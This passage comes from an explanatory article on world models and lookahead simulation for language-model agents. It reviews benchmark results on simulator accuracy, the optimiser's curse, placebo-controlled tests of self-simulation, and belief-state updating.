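| ScienceWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The two near-perfect scores come from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which have fixed rules. In both, Li's team also gave the simulator an advantage that a real agent would lack, a full description of the initial state, which can include what is inside a closed drawer. In the other environments, the simulator had to infer hidden facts from the history.

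To test long rollouts, the team let an agent complete a task entirely inside the trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start to get a consistency ratio. A ratio of 1 means the actions planned in the simulator succeeded as often as those chosen in the real environment.

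Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The TextWorld ratio is far better than the one-step score of 70.6% would suggest, since at that rate only about 3% of ten-step rollouts would be entirely right. But many of the "errors" were different wordings of the same state, and the tasks were easy enough that most agents solved nearly all of them. The ratio is also a fairly lenient measure because it compares overall success rates, not individual attempts, and in a few cases it was above 1.

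WebShop was harder mainly because of its search results. General knowledge of how shopping sites work doesn't include which products a particular shop will list for a query. When rollouts started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, so most of the simulator's apparent weakness over long rollouts came from missing a few facts about the shop.

More data and larger models helped most in varied environments. In the three rule-based environments, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded attempts, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as larger ones. Accuracy on WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 attempts, and accuracy on StableToolBench was still improving at 160,000.

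The simulators' accuracy also depends on their training data. They had learned from GPT-4o's behaviour and were less reliable for weaker agents, whose odd actions led to states that GPT-4o rarely reached. In one ScienceWorld experiment, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 with 4,000 training attempts by GPT-4o, and 0.81 with the same number drawn from four different agents. Training only on competent behaviour is a particular problem for lookahead, because an agent needs to simulate bad actions to reject them, and the simulator will have seen few of their consequences.

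Short predictions can be useful even when longer ones become inaccurate. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so Li's team had agents simulate the purchase first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. Allowing 50 checks gave smaller gains, to 25.6% and 51.5%. The researchers suggest that repeated checking changes the agent's context and behaviour, which makes the simulator less accurate.

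Video simulators also become less accurate over long rollouts. In *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), the PAN Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence found that errors accumulated in all the models it tested. Realistic images alone did not improve planning.

### What can be checked in a program

When a language model writes the simulator as a program, other software can check the program before the agent relies on it. This software can confirm that the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, that every permitted action has a defined result, and that the rules allow each state to be reached. It can find dead states, where no action is possible although the task isn't over. It can also replay recorded steps, as Lehrach and colleagues' tests did.

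A reader can judge whether a free-text prediction such as "the page will show the matching flights" sounds plausible, or compare it with the real page afterwards. But the prediction has no list of states or transition rules to inspect, so the reader can't establish what the same model would predict in every other state.

A program can pass these checks and still be inaccurate, as Aguilar Martín's war game showed. In one game that GPT-4 wrote for *ByteSized32* (2023), the player had to refill a hole with soil before placing a treasure box in it. Even after GPT-4 revised its games, only 51% of three-step sequences in them modelled the physical world accurately.

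More recent models write programs that run reliably, but the programs often describe a different situation from the one in the prompt. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal simulators, with three attempts per game. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, but only 28 had the same structure as the researchers' reference.

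The most common fault was adding structure that wasn't in the game's description. In one auction-like game, the description allowed two bid levels and ruled out invented amounts, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a valid simulator with four bid levels and 101 states. Even a planner that searched well would be solving a different game if it used this simulator.

The average overlap with the reference was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1. This probably understates the quality of the simulators, because the score also drops when a model divides the same game into finer steps. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and they didn't test whether the differences led to worse plans. The results are good evidence that a mechanical audit misses most differences in structure, but weaker evidence about how accurate the best models' simulators could be.

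*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators directly with the real environment in four Atari games. A language model used selected records of play and a file describing the game's objects, controls and layout to write a program that predicts how the game changes. The team tested the program by holding down each available action for 8 frames (16 in a skiing game) in both the program and the real game. A prediction counted as right only if the player ended up at exactly the same pixel position in both.

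In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game with ladders, ropes and moving enemies, the program correctly predicted the result of the planner's chosen action 48.7% of the time. The figure was 0.3% for an earlier program-based method and 2% for a language model that predicted the next state directly. Yet the main planner reached five of eight subgoals with each of the three simulators.

The planner also reached five subgoals with previews from the real game, so its planning ability may have been the limit. When Claude 4 Sonnet did the planning, it reached all eight subgoals with real previews and five with each simulator. Each result comes from a single run, but the results suggest that a stronger planner can gain more from accurate predictions.

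Two kinds of error remained common. The program was deterministic, so it couldn't represent enemies that move at random. As a result, an action that looked safe in the preview could still fail. A small error in one frame could also grow over the following frames. Predicting opponents who deliberately choose their moves, as in the board game Diplomacy, is even harder.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

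The accuracy figures for individual actions in Montezuma's Revenge show how an average can mislead:

| Action held for 8 frames | Language model predicting directly | Mind-Studio program |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 99% | 99% |
| Fire | 99% | 0% |
| Up | 1% | 1% |
| Down | 48% | 0% |
| Left | 0% | 48% |
| Right | 0% | 49% |

Averaged over all available actions, the direct predictions were more accurate, at 31% compared with 25%. But most of that score came from actions that leave the player standing still, and the predictions were never correct for moves to the left or right. Across the four games and five planners, Dong and colleagues made 56 comparisons between simulators that differed in accuracy on the chosen action. The more accurate simulator led to a better result in 16 comparisons, the same result in 28 and a worse result in 12.

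The kitchen robot has the same problem. A simulator could correctly predict the position of every cupboard, chair and plate after the window opens, but the robot would still make the wrong choice if the simulator got only the papers wrong.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how different errors affect an agent's success in a small grid world, where it must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six do not, such as the position of a wandering object. The researchers added random errors mostly to one group or the other, adjusting the amounts so that total error differed by only 1%. The agent succeeded 97% of the time when the errors were mostly in the irrelevant numbers, but only 37% of the time when they were mostly in the relevant ones.

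They propose measuring decision-relevant prediction error instead. For a rollout of H steps, let ŝₜⱼ be the predicted value of the j-th number at step t, and let sₜⱼ be its true value. The measure is the average over many rollouts of:

(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²

The weight wⱼ reflects how much the j-th number matters for the task, and is zero if it doesn't matter. Over 55 simulators, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, while decision-relevant error had one of −0.84. (A correlation of −1 would mean that every increase in error went with lower success.)

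How much a simulator's errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the game, a colour signal that had been irrelevant in the first showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a deadly trap. With a simulator that often got the colour wrong, the planner succeeded 97% of the time in the first version but only 82% in the second. Errors in relevant numbers also did more harm when the planner looked further ahead.

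The experiment's design partly explains this result, because the planner read only the six relevant numbers and errors in the others could not affect its choices. The measure also worked much less well on the seven simulators that had learned from data. Neither measure ranked these reliably, and the simulator with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time.

In one such failure, a simulator was trained on 12,000 random moves, and the agent picked up the key in only a few of them. The simulator therefore predicted that the agent would still not have the key after picking it up. Every simulated route to the goal stopped at the locked door, and the agent never succeeded. The simulator's average error was small for each of the twelve numbers, so to find this fault, a tester has to check its predictions for the moment when the agent picks up the key.

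### Training predictions to separate the options

To help an agent choose between actions, developers can train a simulator to describe how the actions' results differ. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses records of 7,730 situations, each showing what happened after several different actions on the same web page. A small model predicts the result of one action. A second language model, which is not given the action, reads the prediction and two real pages, one that followed this action and one that followed another. The small model gets a reward if the second model picks the correct page.

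After this training, the predictions identified the right page 80.8% of the time, up from 62.9% before it. Training the same model on the same data to reproduce the whole next page instead lowered the score to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Chae and colleagues had tried to avoid this copying problem, in which a model gets most of the page right without describing the one change that distinguishes the two actions.

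The team then tested the predictions on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent:

| How the agent chose each action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Proposed one action and took it | 13.9% |
| Proposed five actions and picked one | 21.8% |
| Proposed five, read a prediction for each, and picked one | 28.5% |

More than half of the total gain came from considering several actions without predictions. Adding predictions raised the number of solved tasks by 11, which is encouraging but not a precise estimate of their benefit.

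Greater accuracy doesn't always bring gains like this. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent chose the right action less often with noisy predictions than with none, but more often when given the true next observation. A simulator therefore has to reach a certain quality before it is worth using.

Their system, WorldEvolver, improves its predictions without further training. It stores what happened after earlier actions and retrieves similar cases, and it writes general rules when a prediction turns out to be wrong. With Google's Gemma-4-26B, exact predictions rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. An optional filter shows the agent only predictions to which the model assigns a very high probability. The effect on task success was much smaller:

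| Agent model and environment | No predictions | All predictions | Only confident predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 23.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | 44.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

In these figures, a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and the differences from having no predictions are within the margin of error. The unfiltered predictions appear to have hurt the stronger model, which can already infer many results without them. A prediction can also be right without being useful. Gemma changed its intended action on only 5% to 17% of the steps where it was given one. Clearing the memory before each test sequence cut exact predictions in ScienceWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%, but clearing it before each task lowered success by only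 about one percentage point.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the action with the highest predicted value creates a further error, even if the predictions are right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and the simulator's prediction for each is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. The four equally likely pairs of predictions are 8 and 8, 8 and 2, 2 and 8, and 2 and 2. The higher prediction is 8 in three cases and 2 in one, so it averages 6.5, although the chosen action is always worth 5. Picking the highest prediction tends to pick one that is too high, an effect that decision analysts call the optimiser's curse.

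The agent loses nothing in this example except accurate expectations, since both actions are equally good. It does lose when some predictions are noisier than others. Suppose a safe action is worth 5 and the simulator predicts it exactly. The alternatives are all worth 3, but their predictions are off by 3 in either direction, so each looks like either 6 or 0. The agent picks an alternative whenever at least one of them looks like 6:

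| Number of alternatives | Chance of picking a worse action | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.5 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 3.0 |

This agent does worse when it considers more actions, because each added action is another chance for an overestimate. Looking further ahead can also make it do worse if predictions about later events are noisier. An error that raises every prediction equally does no harm, because the actions keep the same ranking.

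Averaging several simulations of each action reduces random errors, but not a mistake the simulator makes every time. A more general remedy is to move each prediction towards the usual value for actions of that kind, and further when the simulator is less reliable. In the example, an agent that knew the alternatives were usually worth 3 would ignore a prediction of 6 and take the safe action.

The kitchen robot needs to be careful with this remedy because its kitchen is unusual. Only one kitchen in twenty is draughty, and the robot should use the fan instead of opening the window if the chance of scattered papers is above one in six. Suppose its simulator correctly predicts a gust in 90% of draughty kitchens and wrongly predicts one in 10% of ordinary kitchens. When it predicts a gust, the kitchen is draughty with probability 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. The chance of scattered papers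 is then about 26%, so the robot should use the fan. If the simulator gives false warnings in 20% of ordinary kitchens, the chance of scattered papers after a warning is only about 16%, just below the threshold, so the robot should open the window.

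## What does simulation add to what the agent already knows?

A language model predicts the result of an action from its trained weights and the text in its prompt. It has the same weights and text when it chooses an action without predicting anything. So if predictions improve its choices, they must do so without giving it new facts.

Researchers usually test whether predictions help by removing the simulator and measuring how much worse the agent does. Gu and colleagues did this with WebDreamer, and Chae and colleagues did it with WMA. In both cases, the agent succeeded less often. But removing the simulator also removes the text that describes each candidate action, so the agent may have done worse because it lost the prediction or because it lost a reminder of what the action was for or what it had seen earlier. Medical trials deal with this problem by giving the control group a placebo,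 a pill without the active ingredient.

### Placebos for predictions

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, applied the same idea to lookahead. They kept a planner like WebDreamer's fixed and changed only the note it read about each candidate action. A language model acting as scorer reads the task, the recent history, one action a and its note n, then rates the action from 1 to 9. The action's score is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives to each digit:

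score(a) = Σ r × p(r | h, a, n), for r = 1, 2, …, 9

The agent takes the action with the highest score.

The test used 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks. Each decision had four candidate actions: one chosen by a classical planner, two other possible actions, and one that was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a place the agent had left. ALFWorld's rules are written in PDDL, so the planner could work out the shortest way to finish the task after each candidate action. A choice counted as correct if no other candidate led to a shorter plan. Choosing at random would be correct about 26% of the time.

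The test used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in non-thinking mode, and Google's Gemma-4-31B. Each model scored the actions and wrote its own predictions and statements of intent. The table gives accuracy without notes, then the change in percentage points from each kind of note.

| Note about each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
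| Generic text: a neutral sentence as long as the model's prediction | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Intent: what the action is meant to achieve | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Self-simulation: the model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Shuffled simulation: the prediction for a different candidate | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| Flipped outcome: success reported as failure, and failure as success | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
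| Shuffled true state: the real result of a different candidate | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| True dynamics: the real result, with newly visible objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True next state: the complete real result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

False notes made the scorers' choices worse and true notes made them better, so the scorers clearly used the notes. But the models' own predictions made almost no difference, and the scores with and without these predictions had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97.

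In one example, the agent's task was to examine a CD under a desk lamp. It was standing at a garbage can and had just seen the CD there. Without notes on the result of each action, Llama-8B scored taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the garbage can at 6.82. Since the agent was already at the garbage can, going there would only return "Nothing happens." But Llama-8B predicted that the agent would arrive and find the CD. With this prediction as its note, the useless move's score rose to 7.47, and the agent chose it over taking the CD. The move scored 5.04 when the note gave the true result.

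A variation of the test shows how an experiment without placebos can mislead. In this version, the scorer was given all four actions together and picked the best one. Gemma-31B was right 63.6% of the time without notes and 69.2% with its own predictions, so removing the simulator would have suggested that prediction added 5.6 points. But the generic sentence raised accuracy to 70.3%, and statements of intent raised it to 79.2%. In this format, any text next to each action helped Gemma-31B. The other two models did slightly worse with their own predictions than with no notes, as they had when scoring actions separately.

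### Why the models' own predictions didn't help

In ALFWorld, the most important thing to predict is often whether an action will work. To test how much this mattered, Chen and Chen kept the models' predictions but corrected any that were wrong about whether the action was possible. Accuracy rose above the level without notes by 5.2 points for Llama-8B, 2.1 for Qwen-27B and 2.3 for Gemma-31B.

Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. It usually described what the action was supposed to achieve, even when the agent wasn't holding the object to be moved. Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B predicted success for only 25% and 27% of impossible actions, but they rarely chose such actions anyway (3.7% and 2.6% of decisions without notes).

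The larger models' predictions also flagged the impossible action more often when the scorer already ranked it last and a warning was least needed. In those decisions, Qwen-27B's predictions flagged it 83.6% of the time and Gemma-31B's 80.4%. In the other decisions, where a warning could have changed the ranking, both models' predictions flagged it about 62% of the time.

Asking the models to check an action's preconditions before predicting its result made them better at spotting impossible actions. Gemma-31B predicted success for only 3% of them, but its choices did not improve. Qwen-27B's accuracy was only 1.3 points higher than without notes. Llama-8B overcorrected and predicted failure for a quarter of the possible actions.

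Predictions from a different model could help if that model had more knowledge than the agent. Llama-8B's accuracy was 5.0 points higher with Qwen-27B's predictions than without notes, and it chose impossible actions in 12.5% of decisions, down from 20.7%. Gemma-31B, which already recognised impossible actions about as well as Qwen-27B, gained nothing from the same predictions. Llama-8B's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models by about 3 points.

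True results helped most when the agent needed to explore. In 572 decisions, the best action was to visit or open a place where the agent hadn't yet looked. In these decisions, the true next observation raised accuracy by 20.3 points for Llama-8B, 21.3 for Qwen-27B and 18.1 for Gemma-31B, while the models' own predictions changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points. Judging from the overall figures, true results raised accuracy in the other 1,018 decisions by about 6 points for Llama-8B and 1 to 3 points for the larger models.

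The grading partly explains this difference. The planner that determined the correct answers had access to every object's location, so the correct choice might be a particular drawer even if nothing the agent had seen suggested it. Showing the agent the drawer's real contents solves this problem, but no prediction based on the agent's own knowledge could do so reliably. A large part of the 8 to 11 points therefore reflects information about the room that the agent lacked and could not have gained by reasoning better about the future.

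### Predictions helped more over whole episodes

Chen and Chen also had the two larger models play 134 complete games of up to 40 steps each. They left out Llama-8B because it solved only 9 of 274 games in a pilot run. At every step, the agent sampled eight actions, kept up to four different ones, and took the highest-scoring one. A reactive version took the model's first-choice action without comparing alternatives.

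| How the agent chose | Qwen-27B solved | Qwen-27B average steps | Gemma-31B solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 74.6% | 17.4 | 77.6% |
| Compared actions without notes | 81.3% | 17.3 | 70.9% |
| With statements of intent | 86.6% | 15.8 | 73.9% |
| With recalled observations | 87.3% | 14.7 | 72.4% |
| With shuffled simulations | 76.1% | 20.8 | not tested |
| With its own simulations | 90.3% | 13.7 | 76.9% |
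| With true next states | 88.8% | 12.7 | 77.6% |

Self-simulation raised the number of games Qwen-27B solved from 109 to 121, about as many as it solved when it was given the true results. But the predicted locations of objects were mostly wrong. When the agent went to a new place because its simulation had put the target object there, the object was there 32% of the time, twice as often as on first visits without notes (16%). Qwen-27B already had rough information about where household objects tend to be, and writing predictions led it to use that information when choosing where to look.

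Self-simulation also reduced the share of moves that returned to a place the agent had already visited, from 39% to 32%. In one game, the agent had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, two cabinets and the safe, then searched the same shelves again and failed. With simulations, it first checked an armchair where it had imagined a watch. The watch wasn't there, but the agent went on to other likely places, found it in a drawer and finished in 16 steps.

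Notes that recalled past observations, without predicting anything, had much of the same effect as self-simulation. Each note repeated what the agent had last seen at the place it was considering, or recorded that it hadn't been there. Qwen-27B solved 117 games with these notes, 8 more than without notes. That is a gain of 6.0 percentage points, compared with 9.0 from self-simulation. Self-simulation solved only four more games than the recalled notes, too few to show whether prediction added anything beyond memory. Statements of intent also helped, and with them the agent solved 116 games.

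The notes had to match the actions to help. When the researchers shuffled Qwen-27B's simulations among the candidate actions, the model solved only 102 games, fewer than with no notes. The drop must therefore come partly from misleading notes and partly from the loss of useful ones.

Chen and Chen conclude that simulation restates what the agent already knows at the moment it makes a choice. Given only the name of an action, the scorer has to search the history for what that action implies, whereas a note supplies this information directly. This explanation is plausible, but the models' prompts included at most the last ten steps of history. If the recalled observations came from the whole episode, some of them may have restored information that was no longer in the scorer's prompt. For example, the agent that searched twelve shelves twice may no longer have had the first few shelves in its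 prompt.

Gemma-31B's results are less encouraging. Comparing actions without notes lowered its success from 77.6% to 70.9%, and adding its own simulations raised success by 6.0 points. Simulation therefore mostly made up for the loss caused by the comparison. Even with true results in place of simulated ones, Gemma-31B did no better than the reactive agent. The gains from recalled observations and statements of intent were too small to be statistically significant.

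The single-decision test always included one impossible action, so spotting such actions might matter more there than elsewhere. The episodes covered two models in one predictable text environment, with one-step lookahead and a single random seed. These results may not apply to models that reason before scoring, since they might recall earlier observations without a separate note.

### Why a prediction can help without adding information

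The limit on what self-simulation can add follows from how the model produces the note. Let w stand for the model's weights, which do not change while it acts. The note n depends on the history h, the action a, the weights w, and random sampling that has no connection to the real outcome. Anyone who made full use of h, a and w would therefore learn nothing more about the outcome o′ from reading n:

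p(o′ | h, a, w, n) = p(o′ | h, a, w)

This is an example of the data processing inequality, which *Quantum information theory* explains for a chain of random variables in which each depends only on the one before. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a given action and model, the inequality is:

I(outcome; note) ≤ I(outcome; history)

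In the kitchen robot example, a gust warning from the simulator raised the probability that the kitchen was draughty from 5% to 32%. If the simulator based its warnings on a moving curtain in the camera image, a robot that already made full use of the image would have taken the curtain into account, so the warning would not change its estimate. If nothing in the image or the rest of the history showed a draught, and the simulator simulated a gust in 5% of kitchens at random, the probability after a warning would still be 5%.

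Real scorers don't make full use of their information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with intercepted encrypted messages that contain an opponent's plans. Someone with unlimited computing power could read the messages, but for anyone else they are useless until a computer decrypts them. Decryption makes their contents usable without adding any information.

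To measure usable information, let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer can actually carry out. Let S(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, where surprise is −log of the probability the rule gave to what really happened. Let S(Y) be the lowest average surprise without X. The usable information that X gives about Y is then:

I_V(X → Y) = S(Y) − S(Y | X)

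If V includes every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing X can increase it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes another measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data, and also concludes that computation can create information for such an observer.

Simulation can be very valuable even without outside information when the consequences take many steps to derive. In Aguilar Martín's Connect Four games, tree search with a program that a language model had written easily beat the same model playing without search. The rules already determined the result of every sequence of moves, so the search only worked out consequences that the model could not work out when it chose a move directly. The household actions in Chen and Chen's test mostly had simple, immediate results, which left less for a simulation to work out.

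Questions about single facts are a useful comparison because answering them shouldn't require derivation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models such questions with reasoning on and off. The weights and questions stayed the same, so any improvement came from better use of stored knowledge. Reasoning raised the chance of a correct answer in all three models and on both question sets they tested.

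In one experiment, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The extra computation helped even though the text contained nothing useful. But filler doesn't always work. A row of dots did not help a model that had to keep track of locked files, and Chen and Chen's generic sentence did not help when models scored actions separately.

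Relevant facts helped more than filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also got the answer right with reasoning off when the researchers added the facts it had recalled to the prompt, leaving out the statement that gave the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models could recall 10–20% of facts only by thinking first.

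Text that a model writes for itself can also mislead it, as the imagined arrival at the garbage can did. On the first of Gekhman and colleagues' question sets, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, which may explain part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

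### Simulators that bring in outside information

This limit doesn't apply to a simulator whose predictions depend on something beyond the scorer's history and weights. Qwen-27B's notes helped Llama-8B because they drew on what a different model had learned. A simulator trained on records of an environment, or a program that someone has checked against those records, can also add information the agent lacks.

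*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared simulators in a small test environment. An agent that searched three steps ahead with a verified program scored 7.5, the same as when it searched with the real environment. A simple rule that reacted to the current state scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted each next state, the agent scored 0.0. However, that agent searched only two steps ahead to limit computation, and some of its failures were due to formatting, because the test treated any badly formatted prediction as no change. Planning a 12-step episode took 0.03 seconds with the program and 86 seconds with the language model.

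When developers control the environment, an agent can try actions in a copy and see real outcomes. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of an agent's sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while the agent waits for its language model to respond. The system can return to a saved state within milliseconds or start several copies from it. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes a similar system that copies a running software tool, so an agent can try alternatives without restarting the tool from a saved file each time. These copies include only what is inside the sandbox, so they can't show how a customer would respond to an email, and restoring a saved state can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

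In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used copied virtual machines to show agents the real on-screen results of possible actions. At each step, the agent proposed three actions, and the system carried out each one and restored the machine before the agent chose. They tested this on 360 everyday computer tasks, with and without a tutorial for the task. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B.

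| What the agent received | Limit of 15 steps | Limit of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tutorial nor previews | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| Real previews, two steps ahead | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Tutorial | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Tutorial and real previews, two steps ahead | 51.6% | 57.7% |

Without a tutorial, real two-step previews raised success by 3 to 4 points, while one-step previews made little difference. With a tutorial, even perfect previews added almost nothing. A good tutorial often explains what each action will do, so the previews may have repeated what the agent could already read. In 40 tasks that the agent solved only with previews, the tutorials had left out steps. The agents may also have used the previews badly. The most common problem in failed attempts was that the agent misjudged whether it had completed the task.

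The benefit of a written plan seems to come from more than the extra text. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave customer-service agents either a plan written in advance for the task or the same number of shuffled words from the company's policy. Agents with the plan succeeded 7.17 percentage points more often, although the uncertainty is large (a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36 points). The shuffled words made no clear difference compared with no guidance.

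A simulator trained on other data may still add nothing if the scorer has learned to choose well without it. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, define a simulator's decision value as the improvement its predictions bring over a scorer trained in the same way without them:

decision value = performance with predictions − performance without predictions

In one study, researchers trained two versions of a scorer on recorded choices in Android apps, and gave one version a predicted next screen for each action. They measured how often an action that matched the recorded choice scored higher than one that did not (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Adding predictions barely changed this measure, by −0.0003 and +0.0005 in two comparisons. Training the scorer on recorded choices had raised it by 0.17 to 0.18, compared with scoring actions by the confidence of the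 model that proposed them.

The scorer without predictions also did well on complete tasks. With actions proposed by Qwen3-VL-8B, it completed 35.3% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 27.6% and 28.4% for two lookahead agents. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because the lookahead agents used prompted scorers instead of trained ones. One of these lookahead agents did better on a set of small web tasks, completing 38.9% compared with 32.0% for the scorer without predictions. The near-zero decision value also applies only to one-step predictions, and it measures agreement with a recorded choice, so a prediction that revealed a better action than the recorded one would have received no credit.

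*Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) provides evidence that simulation helps. Its agents beat alternatives that used a similar amount of computation to revise their actions, make repeated attempts or choose among several candidates, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain. The prompted version beat the best alternative by 5.01 points, and the trained version did so by 10.43 points. But the alternatives imagined no future states, so they also lacked text describing what each action might lead to. Giving them recalled observations, or predictions shuffled among the candidates, would help show how much of the gain came from the predictions themselves.

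## When does general knowledge mislead about a particular situation?

An agent with accurate general knowledge can still choose badly when something about a particular case is unusual. If the agent has all the relevant facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them, simulation can help. If it lacks a relevant fact, any prediction it makes from the same knowledge will have the same gap, so it needs to look, ask someone or run an experiment.

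| Cause of the mistake | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't see a relevant fact | Mugs are usually in the cupboard, but this one is in the dishwasher. | Looking or asking |
| The rules or surroundings are unfamiliar | A plumber has swapped the hot and cold taps. | Simulation if the agent knows about the change, an experiment if it doesn't |
| An action has a side effect or can't be undone | Opening a sealed jar to check the contents spoils them. | Simulation before acting |
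| The agent is wrong about the kind of situation it is in | The robot takes a working stove for a showroom display. | Checking the assumption |

Other people's choices can also upset a plan, and they are harder to predict because people react to what the agent does.

### Facts the agent can't see

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a particular mug. In similar homes, mugs are in the cupboard 70% of the time, in the dishwasher 20% and on a desk 10%. The robot should try the cupboard first, but it can't work out from these figures where this mug is.

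A robot in this position can keep a belief state, which gives a probability b(s) to every possible state s of the world, given everything the robot has seen and done. After each action a and observation o, it updates the belief in two steps:

prediction: b̄(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

correction: b(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × b̄(s′) / C

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a changes state s into s′, and Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of then observing o. Dividing by C makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

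Suppose the robot looks in the cupboard and sees no mug. If the mug were there, its camera would detect it nine times out of ten. Looking doesn't move the mug, so the prediction step changes nothing. The correction step multiplies the cupboard's 70% by the 10% chance of missing a mug there, which leaves 7%. The dishwasher stays at 20% and the desk at 10%. Dividing each figure by their total, 37%, gives 54% for the dishwasher, 27% for the desk and 19% for the cupboard, so the robot should try the dishwasher next.

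Imagining a look in the cupboard can't change the belief in this way. The robot should expect a 63% chance of spotting the mug and a 37% chance of seeing nothing. Its belief that the mug is in the cupboard would rise to 100% in the first case and fall to 19% in the second, which averages, weighted by those chances, to the original 70%. Simulation can still help the robot decide where to look, or whether asking the owner would be quicker. Chen and Chen's results fit this account, since the models' own predictions hardly helped when the best move was to explore.

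In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) used a separate program to update beliefs. At each step, the language model sees the current probabilities but not the log of past actions and observations. The researchers argue that two histories can support exactly the same belief but lead a language model to different actions because they are worded differently.

The engine was tested with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe earns an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two readings that agree, the agent can be 97% sure, and opening the door earns an average of about 6.7 points.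 The agent therefore does better to wait for a second reading.

With the engine, GPT-4o listened 1.45 times on average before it opened a door, and it chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. Two other versions, one that saw only the latest reading and one that kept notes on its beliefs in ordinary sentences, opened a door after a single reading in every game. Each chose the safe door in 32 of 40 games.

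The advantage is uncertain, because a second run with the same engine succeeded in only 21 of 25 games. The researchers also switched off the correction step, so the engine made predictions but never used its observations. The belief stayed at 50% for each door, and 23 of 25 games ran out of time with the agent still listening.

On a larger task with 64 possible hidden states, the three versions' average rewards did not clearly differ. The paper's abstract describes an improvement over six alternatives on both tasks, but the researchers ran only two of the six. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might wait for a second reading without help.

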